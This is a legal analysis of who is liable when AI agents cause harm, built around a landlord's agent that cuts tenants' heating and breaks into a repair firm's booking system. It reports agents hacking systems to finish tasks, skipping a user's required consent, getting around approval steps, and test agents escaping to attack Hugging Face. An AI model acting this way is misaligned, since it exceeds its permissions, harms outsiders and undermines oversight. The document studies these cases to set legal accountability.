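*Acting with AI* explains that under a California law, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defense. The property company therefore cannot simply argue that the agent did it. But the law does not create liability without fault, so the tenant still has to establish a claim on other grounds.

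So vicarious liability for the agent's own acts seems unavailable in England. American courts have more freedom to impose it, but they would have to extend a rule whose wording assumes the wrongdoer is a person.

### Duties that a company cannot hand over

A non-delegable duty is the organization's own and stays with it no matter who or what does the work, so there is no need to treat the software as an employee.

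The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). Annie Woodland was ten when she suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractor's staff had supervised her carelessly, even though they were not council employees.

The court wanted to keep such duties narrow. The victim must be especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, must already be in the defendant's custody or care, and must have no control over how the defendant performs its duty. The defendant must have given a contractor a function that is an essential part of that duty, and the contractor must have performed it carelessly. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) calls these duties rare and gives prisons, care homes and schools as examples.

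The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added a discussion of non-delegable duties to the final version of its statement. Its example is a National Health Service trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which uses an AI diagnostic tool it has bought. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken responsibility for providing. A&O Shearman adds that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It would then have to ask a court to make the developer contribute.

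The example leaves open what happens if the developer was careful too. In *Woodland*, the council was responsible for its contractor's carelessness. If the tool misses a tumor although everyone who built and used it took reasonable care, there is no carelessness for the trust to be responsible for. Under Mishcon de Reya's broader summary, the trust is liable for any harm from the AI that the trust had a duty to prevent. A court could accept that version, but it would be going further than *Woodland*.

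### What the company owes its tenants

An ordinary tenant does not fit the *Woodland* test well. Tenants run their own households, and most can buy an electric heater or stay with a friend, so they are not in the landlord's care. The argument would be much stronger if the company ran a care home and its agent controlled the heating for bedridden residents.

American law is often more favorable to tenants. Courts in many states treat at least part of a landlord's duty to keep a building safe as non-delegable, so the landlord is liable when a repair contractor does careless work. If the property company had hired a management firm, and the firm carelessly let its own AI agent turn off the boilers, the tenant might be able to recover from the property company on this basis. When the company runs the agent itself, there is no careless contractor, so the tenant would have to persuade a court that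 the duty also covers software failures.

The lease may be a better basis for a claim. If the company promised to supply heat, it broke that promise when the heat went off, however careful it had been. A landlord also usually promises not to interfere with a tenant's use of the home, and the company may break that promise if its agent locks a tenant out at midnight. What the tenant can recover depends on the wording of the lease and on local housing law.

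None of this helps the repair firm or its customers. They have no lease, they were not in the company's care, and the company owes them no duties as a landlord.

### Inherently dangerous work

Under two sections of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a client who hires a contractor for certain dangerous work is liable if the contractor fails to take reasonable precautions, even if the client chose the contractor well. Section 416 covers work that the client should recognize as likely to create a "peculiar risk" of physical harm unless someone takes special precautions. Section 427 covers work with a special danger that the client knows or should expect to be a normal part of it. The sections overlap, and courts often discuss them together.

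Demolition is a typical example. In 1959 the Supreme Court of New Jersey allowed a claim against a city parking authority after its demolition contractor knocked part of a wall onto the building next door. Careless driving on the way to a job usually does not qualify, because it is an ordinary risk that has little to do with the work itself.

The property company could be liable under these sections if it hired a firm to replace gas boilers and the firm's carelessness caused an explosion. Answering tenants' messages involves no comparable danger. Running the heating is a closer case, since a shutdown in midwinter can kill a frail person, but a boiler that is off is less obviously dangerous than demolition work. If the management firm's agent had sole control of the heating in a building for the elderly, a court might find the danger special enough for these sections to apply.

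Sections 416 and 427 make a client liable for a contractor's carelessness, so they do not cover an accident that happened even though everyone took reasonable care.

### Reservoirs, explosives and cars

Strict liability goes further, because the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the landowner had hired competent engineers to build a reservoir, and they failed to deal with old mine shafts beneath the site. The landowner had not been careless, but he had to pay for the damage when the water escaped, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do harm if it got out.

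Some of IMDA's working group likened a disobedient agent to escaping water. Even if the comparison is sound, English courts have narrowed the rule on such escapes so much that it would help neither of the property company's victims. The use of the land must be extraordinary and exceptionally dangerous, and the thing must escape from the land. The rule now protects only interests in land, so the tenant could not use it to recover for an illness, and neither could the repair firm, which suffered no damage to land.

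The American version covers "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. An agent that books plumbers creates no such risk, and although one that controls boilers creates more, temperature alerts and a person on call can remove most of it. It also gets harder to argue that using an agent is uncommon as more businesses do it.

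Gervais and Nay mention the law on animals, which may be a closer comparison. Someone who keeps a dog knowing that it bites is usually liable for the next bite, even if the dog was on a strong leash, and courts don't have to decide what the dog intended. Similarly, a deployer that kept using an agent after it had broken into one company's system might have to pay for the next break-in regardless of its precautions. But people don't design dogs as they do AI agents, and Gervais and Nay use the comparison mainly to show that the law can deal with purposeful behavior by something that is not a person.

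Florida's rule that a car's owner pays for the driver's negligence comes closest to making an organization pay for harm done with something it entrusts to someone else. The state's courts treat a motor vehicle as a "dangerous instrumentality", so the owner is liable even if the driver had a perfect record. The courts have also applied the rule to golf carts, but it does not cover stolen cars.

For an individual who lends a car, a Florida statute generally caps liability at $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per accident and $50,000 for property damage, with up to $500,000 more for economic losses if the driver has too little insurance. The legislature kept liability without fault but made its cost more predictable.

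A Florida court could not easily apply the rule to the property company, because an AI agent is not a vehicle and the owner's liability depends on a person driving carelessly. The court would have to decide both that software can be a dangerous instrumentality and that it can be negligent.

None of these strict liability rules plausibly covers an ordinary software agent today. But an agent may be used in an activity that is already subject to strict liability. If a demolition company lets an agent set off explosives, the company is strictly liable for the blast, as it would be if an employee had set them off.

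### The case for strict liability

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for these claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. In the property company's case, $400 of checks on irreversible actions cut the expected monthly harm from $20,000 to $9,200. The company gets most of the benefit from the agent, but its victims bear the remaining loss under negligence law. Strict liability would shift that loss to the company.

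The most persuasive economic argument for strict liability is that it gives a company a reason to limit how much it uses its agent. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the company took enough care on each task, and seldom whether it should have used the agent less often. Suppose a company could have its agent adjust the heating every hour instead of once a day. This would save the company $1,000 a month in fuel but cause $1,500 of additional expected harm that no reasonable check could prevent. The company will probably make the change if it pays only for negligence, because its tenants bear the $1,500, but not if it has to pay for the harm itself.

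Under strict liability, victims also wouldn't need to identify a particular failure by a manager. They would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm.

### The case against it

One objection is that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. The table compares what each kind would pay in the example, assuming that victims can prove every valid claim and that a court considers it negligent to leave irreversible actions unchecked.

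| | Monthly cost to the company under negligence | Monthly cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Company that checks irreversible actions | $400 | $9,600 |
| Company that does not | $10,800 | $20,000 |

The careful company saves $10,400 a month under either rule, so strict liability does not weaken its reason to make the checks. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for cheap precautions that no court would think to require. The objection is stronger as a point about fairness, since the company still has to pay $9,200 a month after doing everything it reasonably could. The financial incentive could shrink if insurers charged careful and careless companies the same premium.

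Open-ended liability is a more serious worry. An average of $9,200 a month is manageable, but a flaw shared by every copy of an agent could affect a thousand landlords at once, a risk insurers would find hard to price. A small landlord might give up a useful agent for fear of a large accident, or go bankrupt after one. Bankruptcy also limits what strict liability can achieve, because a company with $500,000 in assets cannot pay $5 million in damages and has little financial reason to worry about the other $4.5 million.

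Strict liability can also make other people less careful. If the property company pays for every break-in, the repair firm has less reason to replace a system in which one password opens every customer's bookings. Courts can address this by awarding less to careless claimants. The problem is larger if the law makes only developers strictly liable. The property company might then leave the boilers connected to an agent it has doubts about, knowing that the developer would pay for any accident.

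In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can take account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people, whereas a strictly liable company pays for the harm to others without being paid for the benefits. Ramakrishnan, one of the two law professors drafting the American Law Institute's principles on AI liability, is writing about the developers of general-purpose models. In the heating example, suppose the hourly adjustments also gave tenants $800 a month of extra comfort that the company could not charge for. The change would be worthwhile, because the total benefit of $1,800 would exceed the $1,500 in harm. But a strictly liable company would refuse it, because its own saving of $1,000 would be less than the $1,500 it would owe in damages.

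This argument is weaker for most deployers than for developers. A general-purpose model may help millions of people in ways its developer never gets paid for. A landlord's agent mainly serves the landlord and the tenants, and the landlord can recover some of the benefit to tenants through the rent.

Ramakrishnan does not think present negligence law is good enough. The article proposes two changes:

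- Courts should recognize a duty to prevent economic and emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.
- When a model behaves in that way, or clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations, the claimant should be able to go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

Both changes would help the repair firm considerably if courts also applied them to deployers, because breaking into a competitor's or supplier's computer system closely resembles a crime and the firm's losses were economic.

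Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings may become evidence against them. The article therefore calls for regulation before release, with the government or neutral experts checking that developers are properly investigating the risks. A deployer has a similar incentive, on a smaller scale, to discard its failed test results. Strict liability would weaken that incentive because a claimant would no longer need the results to prove fault, though they could still help to prove that the agent caused the harm.

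Judges may leave the law as it is. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. A court reluctant to impose strict liability on a developer would probably be at least as reluctant to impose it on a landlord that bought a finished product.

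### Options in between

A legislature can apply different liability rules to different kinds of accidents. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for defined categories of harm. A state could, for example, make deployers strictly liable for physical injuries caused by agents that control building equipment, but liable for a mistaken invoice only if they were negligent. The EU expert group of 2019 similarly recommended strict liability for technology that operates in public places and can typically cause significant harm.

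Another option is to keep negligence but change who has to prove it, as section 831 of the German Civil Code does for human helpers. The law could shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the defendant controls the relevant evidence, or it could presume fault until the defendant disproves it. This would help the tenant in the cold apartment only if the company had been careless or could not prove that it had been careful.

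Insurance deals with the separate problem of whether the victim gets paid. Gervais and Nay propose compulsory insurance or shared compensation funds for harms where fault is hard to prove. Insurers have started to sell AI liability cover to small businesses. *Acting with AI* warns that insurance alone could make companies less careful, and suggests lower premiums for systems that ask for confirmation before risky actions and keep reliable logs. A cap like Florida's could make such policies cheaper, but people with the worst injuries would not receive full compensation.

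For ordinary deployers, the best of these options may be strict liability limited to physical injury, with compulsory insurance and a cap. It would compensate the people who suffer most, and insurers could estimate its cost more easily than that of unlimited claims. It would require legislation, since judges cannot easily create an insurance scheme or choose a dollar limit.

### Proposals in Washington

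The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

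That position depends on existing law applying to the people responsible, and some lawyers doubt that it does. The main US hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove if nobody wanted the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who supports strict liability for advanced AI, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human without anyone being liable. His warning is slightly overstated for civil claims, since a careless deployer can still be liable for negligence, but it fits the break-in if every company involved was careful.

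Members of Congress put forward several proposals in September and October 2026:

| Proposal | Who could be liable | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | AI companies | Creates a duty of care, lets the government block unsafe models and overrides state AI laws |
| Bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Developers and operators of AI agents | Creates civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents |
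| Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers | Makes developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the negotiators' draft, which could displace laws such as California's AB 316, depending on its final wording. The draft's duty of care is a negligence standard, so it would not make careful companies pay.

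The Hawley-Murphy bill matters most to deployers. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that it covers the operators of agents as well as their developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities, which sounds closer to negligence than to strict liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, used a hearing on September 30 to call for new AI regulation, which the White House and much of his own party oppose.

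Only Trahan's proposal clearly adopts strict liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The sick tenant might then recover damages from the company that trained the model, even if the property company had done nothing wrong. But the proposal would not make the property company strictly liable. The Hawley-Murphy bill might help the repair firm if the property company counts as the agent's operator. It would not help the tenant, because the heating went off without any hacking.

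All three were still proposals in October 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

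## Which harms the deployer had to foresee, and to whom it owed care

Unless a legislature changes the rules, most people harmed by an AI agent will have to sue for negligence. The deployer will often reply that the agent acted on its own, or that nobody could have foreseen what it did. Blaming the agent has had little success so far, but arguing that the harm was unforeseeable can still defeat a claim.

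### Blaming the agent

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

The law firm Baker Botts points out that the section covers everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the business that uses the finished system. The property company could not blame the agent's autonomy even if it knew little about how the supplier's model worked, but it could still argue that the supplier was at fault.

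California bars a company from arguing that it escapes liability because its agent made the decision, but allows the similar-sounding argument that its managers had no reason to expect the harm. If the agent turns off the heating, the company can point out that the agent handled 3,000 winter decisions in tests without a single shutdown. A jury can weigh this evidence of what the managers knew and did against whatever they failed to do.

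Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the forbidden defense anyway. The best-known attempt to use it came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his tickets. According to Bruce Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, disagreed and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Its decision does not bind other courts. There was also little doubt that the error was foreseeable, because any airline would expect a chatbot to get a fare rule wrong occasionally.

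A German court took a similar view of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. On May 28, 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled for two publishing companies after the summaries had confused them with other businesses and linked them to scams and subscription traps. When someone typed in the company name, Google's software had suggested the search that produced the false summary. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, and so was not responsible until someone told it about an obvious violation.

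The Munich court treated Google's AI Overviews as Google's own content because they used new wording and included claims that appeared in no source, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court also thought that treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves.

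The judgment is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the court did not have to decide whether Google could have foreseen the mistake. In June 2026 Google was preparing to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, also objects to blaming the agent. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he compared agents to tools, saying that people don't ask what to do about a tool when it does what someone has told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan quotes the remark in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* and adds that Ferguson regards human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies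 from liability. Hennis (2026) writes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson also said audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrollable systems following their instructions.

These were conference remarks, not a rule. The comparison with a tool also works best when the agent followed instructions. Nobody told the property company's agent to enter the repair firm's booking system, so a court would still have to decide whether the company should have expected it to do something like that.

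### The risk, the type and the manner of harm

Lawyers use "foreseeable" in several senses, which IMDA's working group of lawyers separated. The table applies these senses to the cold apartment block.

| What a reasonable company could foresee | Why it matters | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A risk of harm to people like the claimant | Without it, there is no duty of care | An agent that controls the heating can hurt tenants |
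| The type of harm | Without it, the damage is too remote | A cold apartment can make somebody ill |
| The manner in which the harm happened | Usually it does not matter | The agent turned off a boiler to meet an energy target |

The leading case on the manner of harm is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), from the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy exploring the site knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporized and exploded, burning him severely. The judges accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but they still found liability because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp.

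Almost any accident seems improbable when described in enough detail, so claimants would hardly ever win if they had to show that the defendant could have foreseen every step. The same precaution also often protects against both the likely accident and the strange one. If one worker had stayed beside the manhole, the boy would not have been burned. Similarly, a control that rejects any setting below 64°F protects the tenant whether the agent misreads a schedule, pursues an energy target or obeys a forged message.

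The extent of an injury does not have to be foreseeable either. If the tenant has weak lungs and spends a month in the hospital, the company must pay for the whole month, even if a healthier person would have been ill for only two days.

It can be hard to tell one type of harm from another. Soon after *Hughes*, the English Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, in which a lid slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid at a factory. A splash could foreseeably have burned somebody, but Doughty's burns came from an eruption a minute or two later, caused by a chemical reaction that nobody at the factory knew about. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, and Doughty lost.

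The IMDA group discussed a company that deploys a trading agent. The company would foresee that the agent could lose money through bad trades, but it might not foresee that the agent would steal from other users' accounts. One view in the group was that both are financial losses, so the theft is only an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm.

That description seems too broad. Bad trades and theft have different victims, and a limit on the size of trades would not stop the agent from entering someone else's account. A court would do better to ask whether the company should have foreseen losses from unauthorized use of other people's accounts. The answer might still be yes, but the claimant would need evidence about that specific danger.

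### The assistant that broke into a cloud provider

The group examined these problems most closely in its hypothetical about a personal assistant that breaks into a cloud provider to book a midnight class. The provider had taken its industry's standard security measures. The break-in prolonged its downtime and cost it money. The agent also accidentally made other people's documents public, and some of those people then lost money to identity thieves. According to its recorded reasoning, the agent classed the break-in as a high-impact action but went ahead without waiting for the sleeping user's consent because the class might fill up.

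The argument against liability is that people use such an assistant for everyday jobs like booking restaurants, so hacking a server is arguably "an abnormal and disproportionate escalation". A reasonable supplier might expect a double booking or an unwanted purchase, but not identity theft affecting strangers.

Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds, deploys or uses one has foreseen and accepted the risk. They added that somebody chooses how much freedom an agent has, for instance by giving it a web browser.

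Taken literally, this reply would make everything an agent does foreseeable, merely because the deployer knew it might do something unexpected. Foreseeability would then no longer limit liability. The law of entrustment does not make a car's owner liable merely because the owner knew that drivers sometimes crash. A deployer also cannot act on such a vague expectation, because nobody can estimate the probability of "something unexpected" or the loss it would cause, as Hand's formula requires, or say which precaution would make it less likely. The IMDA group recognized the problem and thought foreseeability would remain in dispute unless the claimant could define a type of harm.

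The argument is much stronger if the claimant makes it specific. For example, a supplier may know from its own tests that its agent, when it cannot reach a file, sometimes looks for another way in and uses access that nobody gave it. The supplier could then identify particular precautions, such as making the agent stop when a service is down. It could also foresee particular harms, because downtime and leaked data are ordinary results of a break-in. Identity theft is a less direct result, but it follows leaks of personal data often enough that a court would probably consider it foreseeable too.

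Which harms were foreseeable may depend on the defendant. The user in the hypothetical is a consumer who may never have heard of an agent breaking into anything. The company that built the assistant could have tested what it did when a document was unavailable. A landlord that uses an agent for 3,000 tenants knows less about the technology than the builder, but a court would expect it to ask more questions than a consumer would.

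### How known incidents change what is foreseeable

A court judges foreseeability by what a reasonable organization would have known when the deployer made its decision. As more incidents become public, deployers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen similar harms.

In the most prominent incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said they had accessed five customer datasets and had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. On August 3, Stan (2026) told general readers in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had breached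 other organizations during testing.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, and that OpenAI tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws, without the safeguards of its public products. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

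California relies on warnings about these models in this test environment, rather than on the general unpredictability of AI. The IMDA hypothetical needed this kind of specific argument. If the state can prove that there were signs of escape weeks earlier, those signs will be its best evidence. California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the incidents before the attack can help show that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

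The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the lawsuit targets something "every major AI lab" faces. A danger that every major lab faces is hard to call unforeseeable. The reply may help OpenAI show that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but Hand's decision about the tugs without radios shows that a whole industry can be careless.

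The lawsuit may never produce a ruling on negligence, because California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that the public shares. The state does not have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a particular victim. It wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face or its customers.

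An attack by experimental models without their usual safeguards is also weak evidence of how a finished product that answers a landlord's messages will behave, so a court would look for incidents more like the landlord's.

Suppose the property company's agent broke into the repair firm's booking system in January 2027. By then PocketOS had lost its database and, more importantly, the Australian Signals Directorate had published its advice about the assistant that interfered with a gym's bookings. A year earlier, before any of these events, the company could have argued much more convincingly that no property manager would have imagined such a break-in.

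Judges and juries also have to guard against hindsight. After a strange accident, somebody can usually find an article that predicted it. The claimant should have to show that a reasonable property manager would have come across the warning, or would have learned of it by asking the supplier a sensible question.

### To whom the company owes care

A company can carelessly create a foreseeable danger without being liable to everyone who suffers from it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railroad guards pushed a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales, which injured Helen Palsgraf farther along the platform. New York's highest court held that she could not recover damages. The guards might have been careless toward the man, but nothing about his package suggested any danger to her.

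Courts in England and Singapore also look for proximity, meaning a close and direct enough relationship between the parties. The IMDA group agreed that, in its hypothetical, harm to the cloud provider and its other customers was foreseeable, but it doubted that the company that built the assistant had a close enough relationship with them. An agent with a web browser can reach almost any computer system, so a duty to everyone it might affect could extend to almost anyone.

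Members of the group offered two replies. The first is that suppliers intend people to use their products on a large scale, and customers expect them to keep fixing security flaws. The second, mentioned earlier, is that control over an agent brings a closer relationship with its potential victims. This reply is more convincing against a deployer than against a developer. The developer of a model may not know that the repair firm exists, while the property company deals with the firm every week and let its agent use the web to order repairs.

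The group also thought that a disclaimer might limit a duty of care or prevent one from arising. That makes sense between a supplier and a user who has read the terms, but it is much harder to see why a warning to the user should reduce the care a company owes to the cloud provider's other customers, who never saw it.

### Losses that are only financial

The law gives much less protection against carelessness when the victim loses only money. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the electricity cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it. The owner did not recover the £1,767 profit it lost on four more batches that it could not melt while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

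American courts usually follow a similar rule between strangers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a huge gas leak near Los Angeles had driven thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The Supreme Court of California held that businesses with no injury or property damage could not recover their lost income.

The main reason is that financial losses can spread without any obvious limit. In 1931 Benjamin Cardozo, who also wrote the majority opinion in *Palsgraf*, warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Another reason is that businesses can often protect themselves through insurance or their own contracts.

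Courts make exceptions where the parties have a close enough relationship. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but he was Air Canada's customer and had relied on its answer. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the Supreme Court of California allowed an airport restaurant to sue a contractor for finishing work on its heating and air conditioning late, even though the contractor's agreement was with the county. New Jersey went further in 1985, when its highest court allowed an airline to sue for its losses after a nearby chemical leak forced it to evacuate its terminal, because the defendants had particular reason to foresee harm to that airline. Singapore applies the same test of duty to financial and physical harm, so it has no separate rule against financial claims, but a claimant must still establish proximity.

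These limits matter more for AI agents than for cars, because most agents send messages, change records and move money. An agent can cost hundreds of people money without damaging anything physical. Deleted data is a borderline case, since courts disagree about whether data counts as property. According to Hennis, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers liable when their defective software destroys data that people do not use for work, but only for products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. A similar rule in the United States would not have helped PocketOS's customers, because the records they lost were for business.

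The limits mainly restrict claims for carelessness, so a person who deliberately hacks a booking system and cancels strangers' appointments would have trouble relying on them. If an agent does the same thing, there may be no person who intended the harm, and the victims may have to sue the deployer for negligence, where the limits apply. This odd result is a good reason to take seriously Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to prevent economic injury.

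The fear of unlimited claims may be weaker in some of these cases. If the booking system's records show that the agent cancelled 30 jobs, the victims are a definite group of 30 customers. But the company could not have known that number in advance. The same password might have opened a system with 30,000 bookings, and an insurer would have had to price that possibility.

### The tenant, the repair firm and its other customers

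These limits cause few problems for the tenant who fell ill. The company is the tenant's landlord, it connected the agent to the heating, and illness is an obvious result of a cold apartment in January. The tenant can also claim wages lost during the illness, because the loss follows from a physical injury. A neighbor who stayed healthy but lost a day's pay because their apartment was too cold to work in would probably have to rely on their lease.

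The repair firm has a weaker claim because its loss is financial. But it does regular business with the property company, and the agent entered its system while doing the company's work. After the gym incident, the firm could plausibly argue that the company should have foreseen this type of interference. The firm may also have a claim under its contract with the company.

The repair firm's other customers have no relationship with the property company, and whether their claims against it would succeed depends largely on what happened to each customer after the agent cancelled their jobs.

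| Customer | Result of the cancelled job | Prospects against the property company |
|---|---|---|
| A café with a broken sink | It closes for a day and loses $1,800 in sales | Poor in most places, because the loss is only financial |
| A homeowner with a leaking pipe | Water ruins a wooden floor | Better, because the homeowner's property is damaged |
| An elderly man with a broken boiler | He gets pneumonia | Best, because he is physically injured |

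The homeowner and the elderly man would still have to show that the company should have foreseen its agent interfering with strangers' repairs. Both claims would fail if the break-in was unforeseeable, however serious the injury. If the company should have foreseen such interference, then water damage and illness are easily foreseeable types of harm, since people call plumbers to prevent them. Each claimant would also have to prove that the plumber would otherwise have come in time.

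The café would have a better claim against the repair firm, because the two have a contract. If the contract guaranteed the appointment, the repair firm may have to pay the $1,800 and could then try to recover it from the property company. If the contract let the repair firm cancel appointments without compensation, the café would probably bear the loss, even though everybody agrees that the property company's agent caused it.

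## Proving what went wrong and dividing the loss

Even if everyone agrees that the property company's agent turned off the heating, the sick tenant must still show, to win in negligence, that the shutdown resulted from something people at the company carelessly did or failed to do. If the tenant succeeds, the companies behind the agent will argue over who pays.

### The "but for" test

Under the "but for" test, the claimant has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In most injury cases, a claimant who proves this to a probability of 51% recovers the whole loss, and one who proves it to 49% recovers nothing.

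Several companies' choices contributed to the shutdown. Suppose the managers had told the agent to cut fuel bills, the developer's model tended to take shortcuts, the link to the heating system accepted any temperature, and nobody was watching at night. Changing any one of these might have kept the heat on, so each may pass the test. The law does not require a single cause, so the tenant can sue the company for its own failure even though the model also contributed.

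Showing what would have happened if the company had acted differently is harder, because an agent's choices vary from run to run. Some members of IMDA's working group thought it might be impossible to find out what went wrong. An expert can inspect ordinary code if its owner hands it over, but with a trained model the expert would also have to judge the training data, and nobody can say exactly how many examples are enough to train a model properly. Other members replied that courts have dealt with difficult evidence before. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce agrees with them, according to Mishcon de Reya.

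The optimists are more convincing about claims against deployers than about claims against developers. The tenant has to show only that a minimum temperature in the controls would have stopped the model from turning off the boiler, not why the model did it. A claim that the developer trained the model badly would be much harder to prove.

### Logs and written reasoning

The best starting point is a log of the agent's actions, with the time of each, the information the agent had received, and the response from each tool. The log might show that the agent sent the shutdown command at 11:40 p.m. without asking for approval. It can also rule out other explanations, such as a forged instruction if no outside message reached the agent that evening. Readings from the boiler are useful because they don't depend on what the agent reported.

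Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. In the IMDA group's hypothetical about the cloud provider, this text shows that the agent considered the user's instruction to ask first and disregarded it. A lawyer could argue from this that a better instruction would have made no difference, so any weakness in the user's wording did not cause the break-in.

That argument depends on the reasoning being accurate. IMDA warns that a model generates this text the same way it generates its other output. The text is not a direct record of how the model reached its decision, and it may leave out steps. An explanation an agent gives afterwards, like the one PocketOS's founder received, is even weaker evidence, because the model writes it in response to an accusation.

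An expert can test an agent's stated reason by changing the facts behind it. Suppose the agent wrote that it turned off the boiler because the apartments were empty. The expert can rerun the task with records showing that the residents were at home. If the agent still turns off the boiler, the empty apartments probably were not the real reason.

### What 100 replays can prove

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects experts to rerun prompts and vary the circumstances to help explain an AI system's output, according to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). In the tenant's case, an expert could restore the agent to its state that night, connect it to a copy of the heating controls, and run the same task many times with and without one safeguard.

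Suppose that without an approval step, the agent turns off the heating in 40 of 100 runs. With the step, it does so in only four of 100, by getting around the restriction.

Because the shutdown did happen, only the 40 harmful runs resemble this case. The company's lawyer might argue that the missing step probably made no difference, since the agent usually left the heating on even without it, but that argument relies on the runs with no shutdown. At most four of the 40 harmful runs would have ended the same way with an approval step, so the step would have prevented at least 36, or 90%. Chance could have affected the counts, but even if the true shutdown rates were 31% without the step and 10% with it, the step would have prevented about two-thirds of the shutdowns.

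On these figures, a safeguard passes the test if it cuts the shutdown rate by more than half. If a written warning reduced the shutdowns from 40 to 25, it would have prevented only about 38% of them, assuming it never caused a shutdown itself. The company may have been careless to omit such a cheap warning, but the tenant would probably fail to prove that the omission caused the illness.

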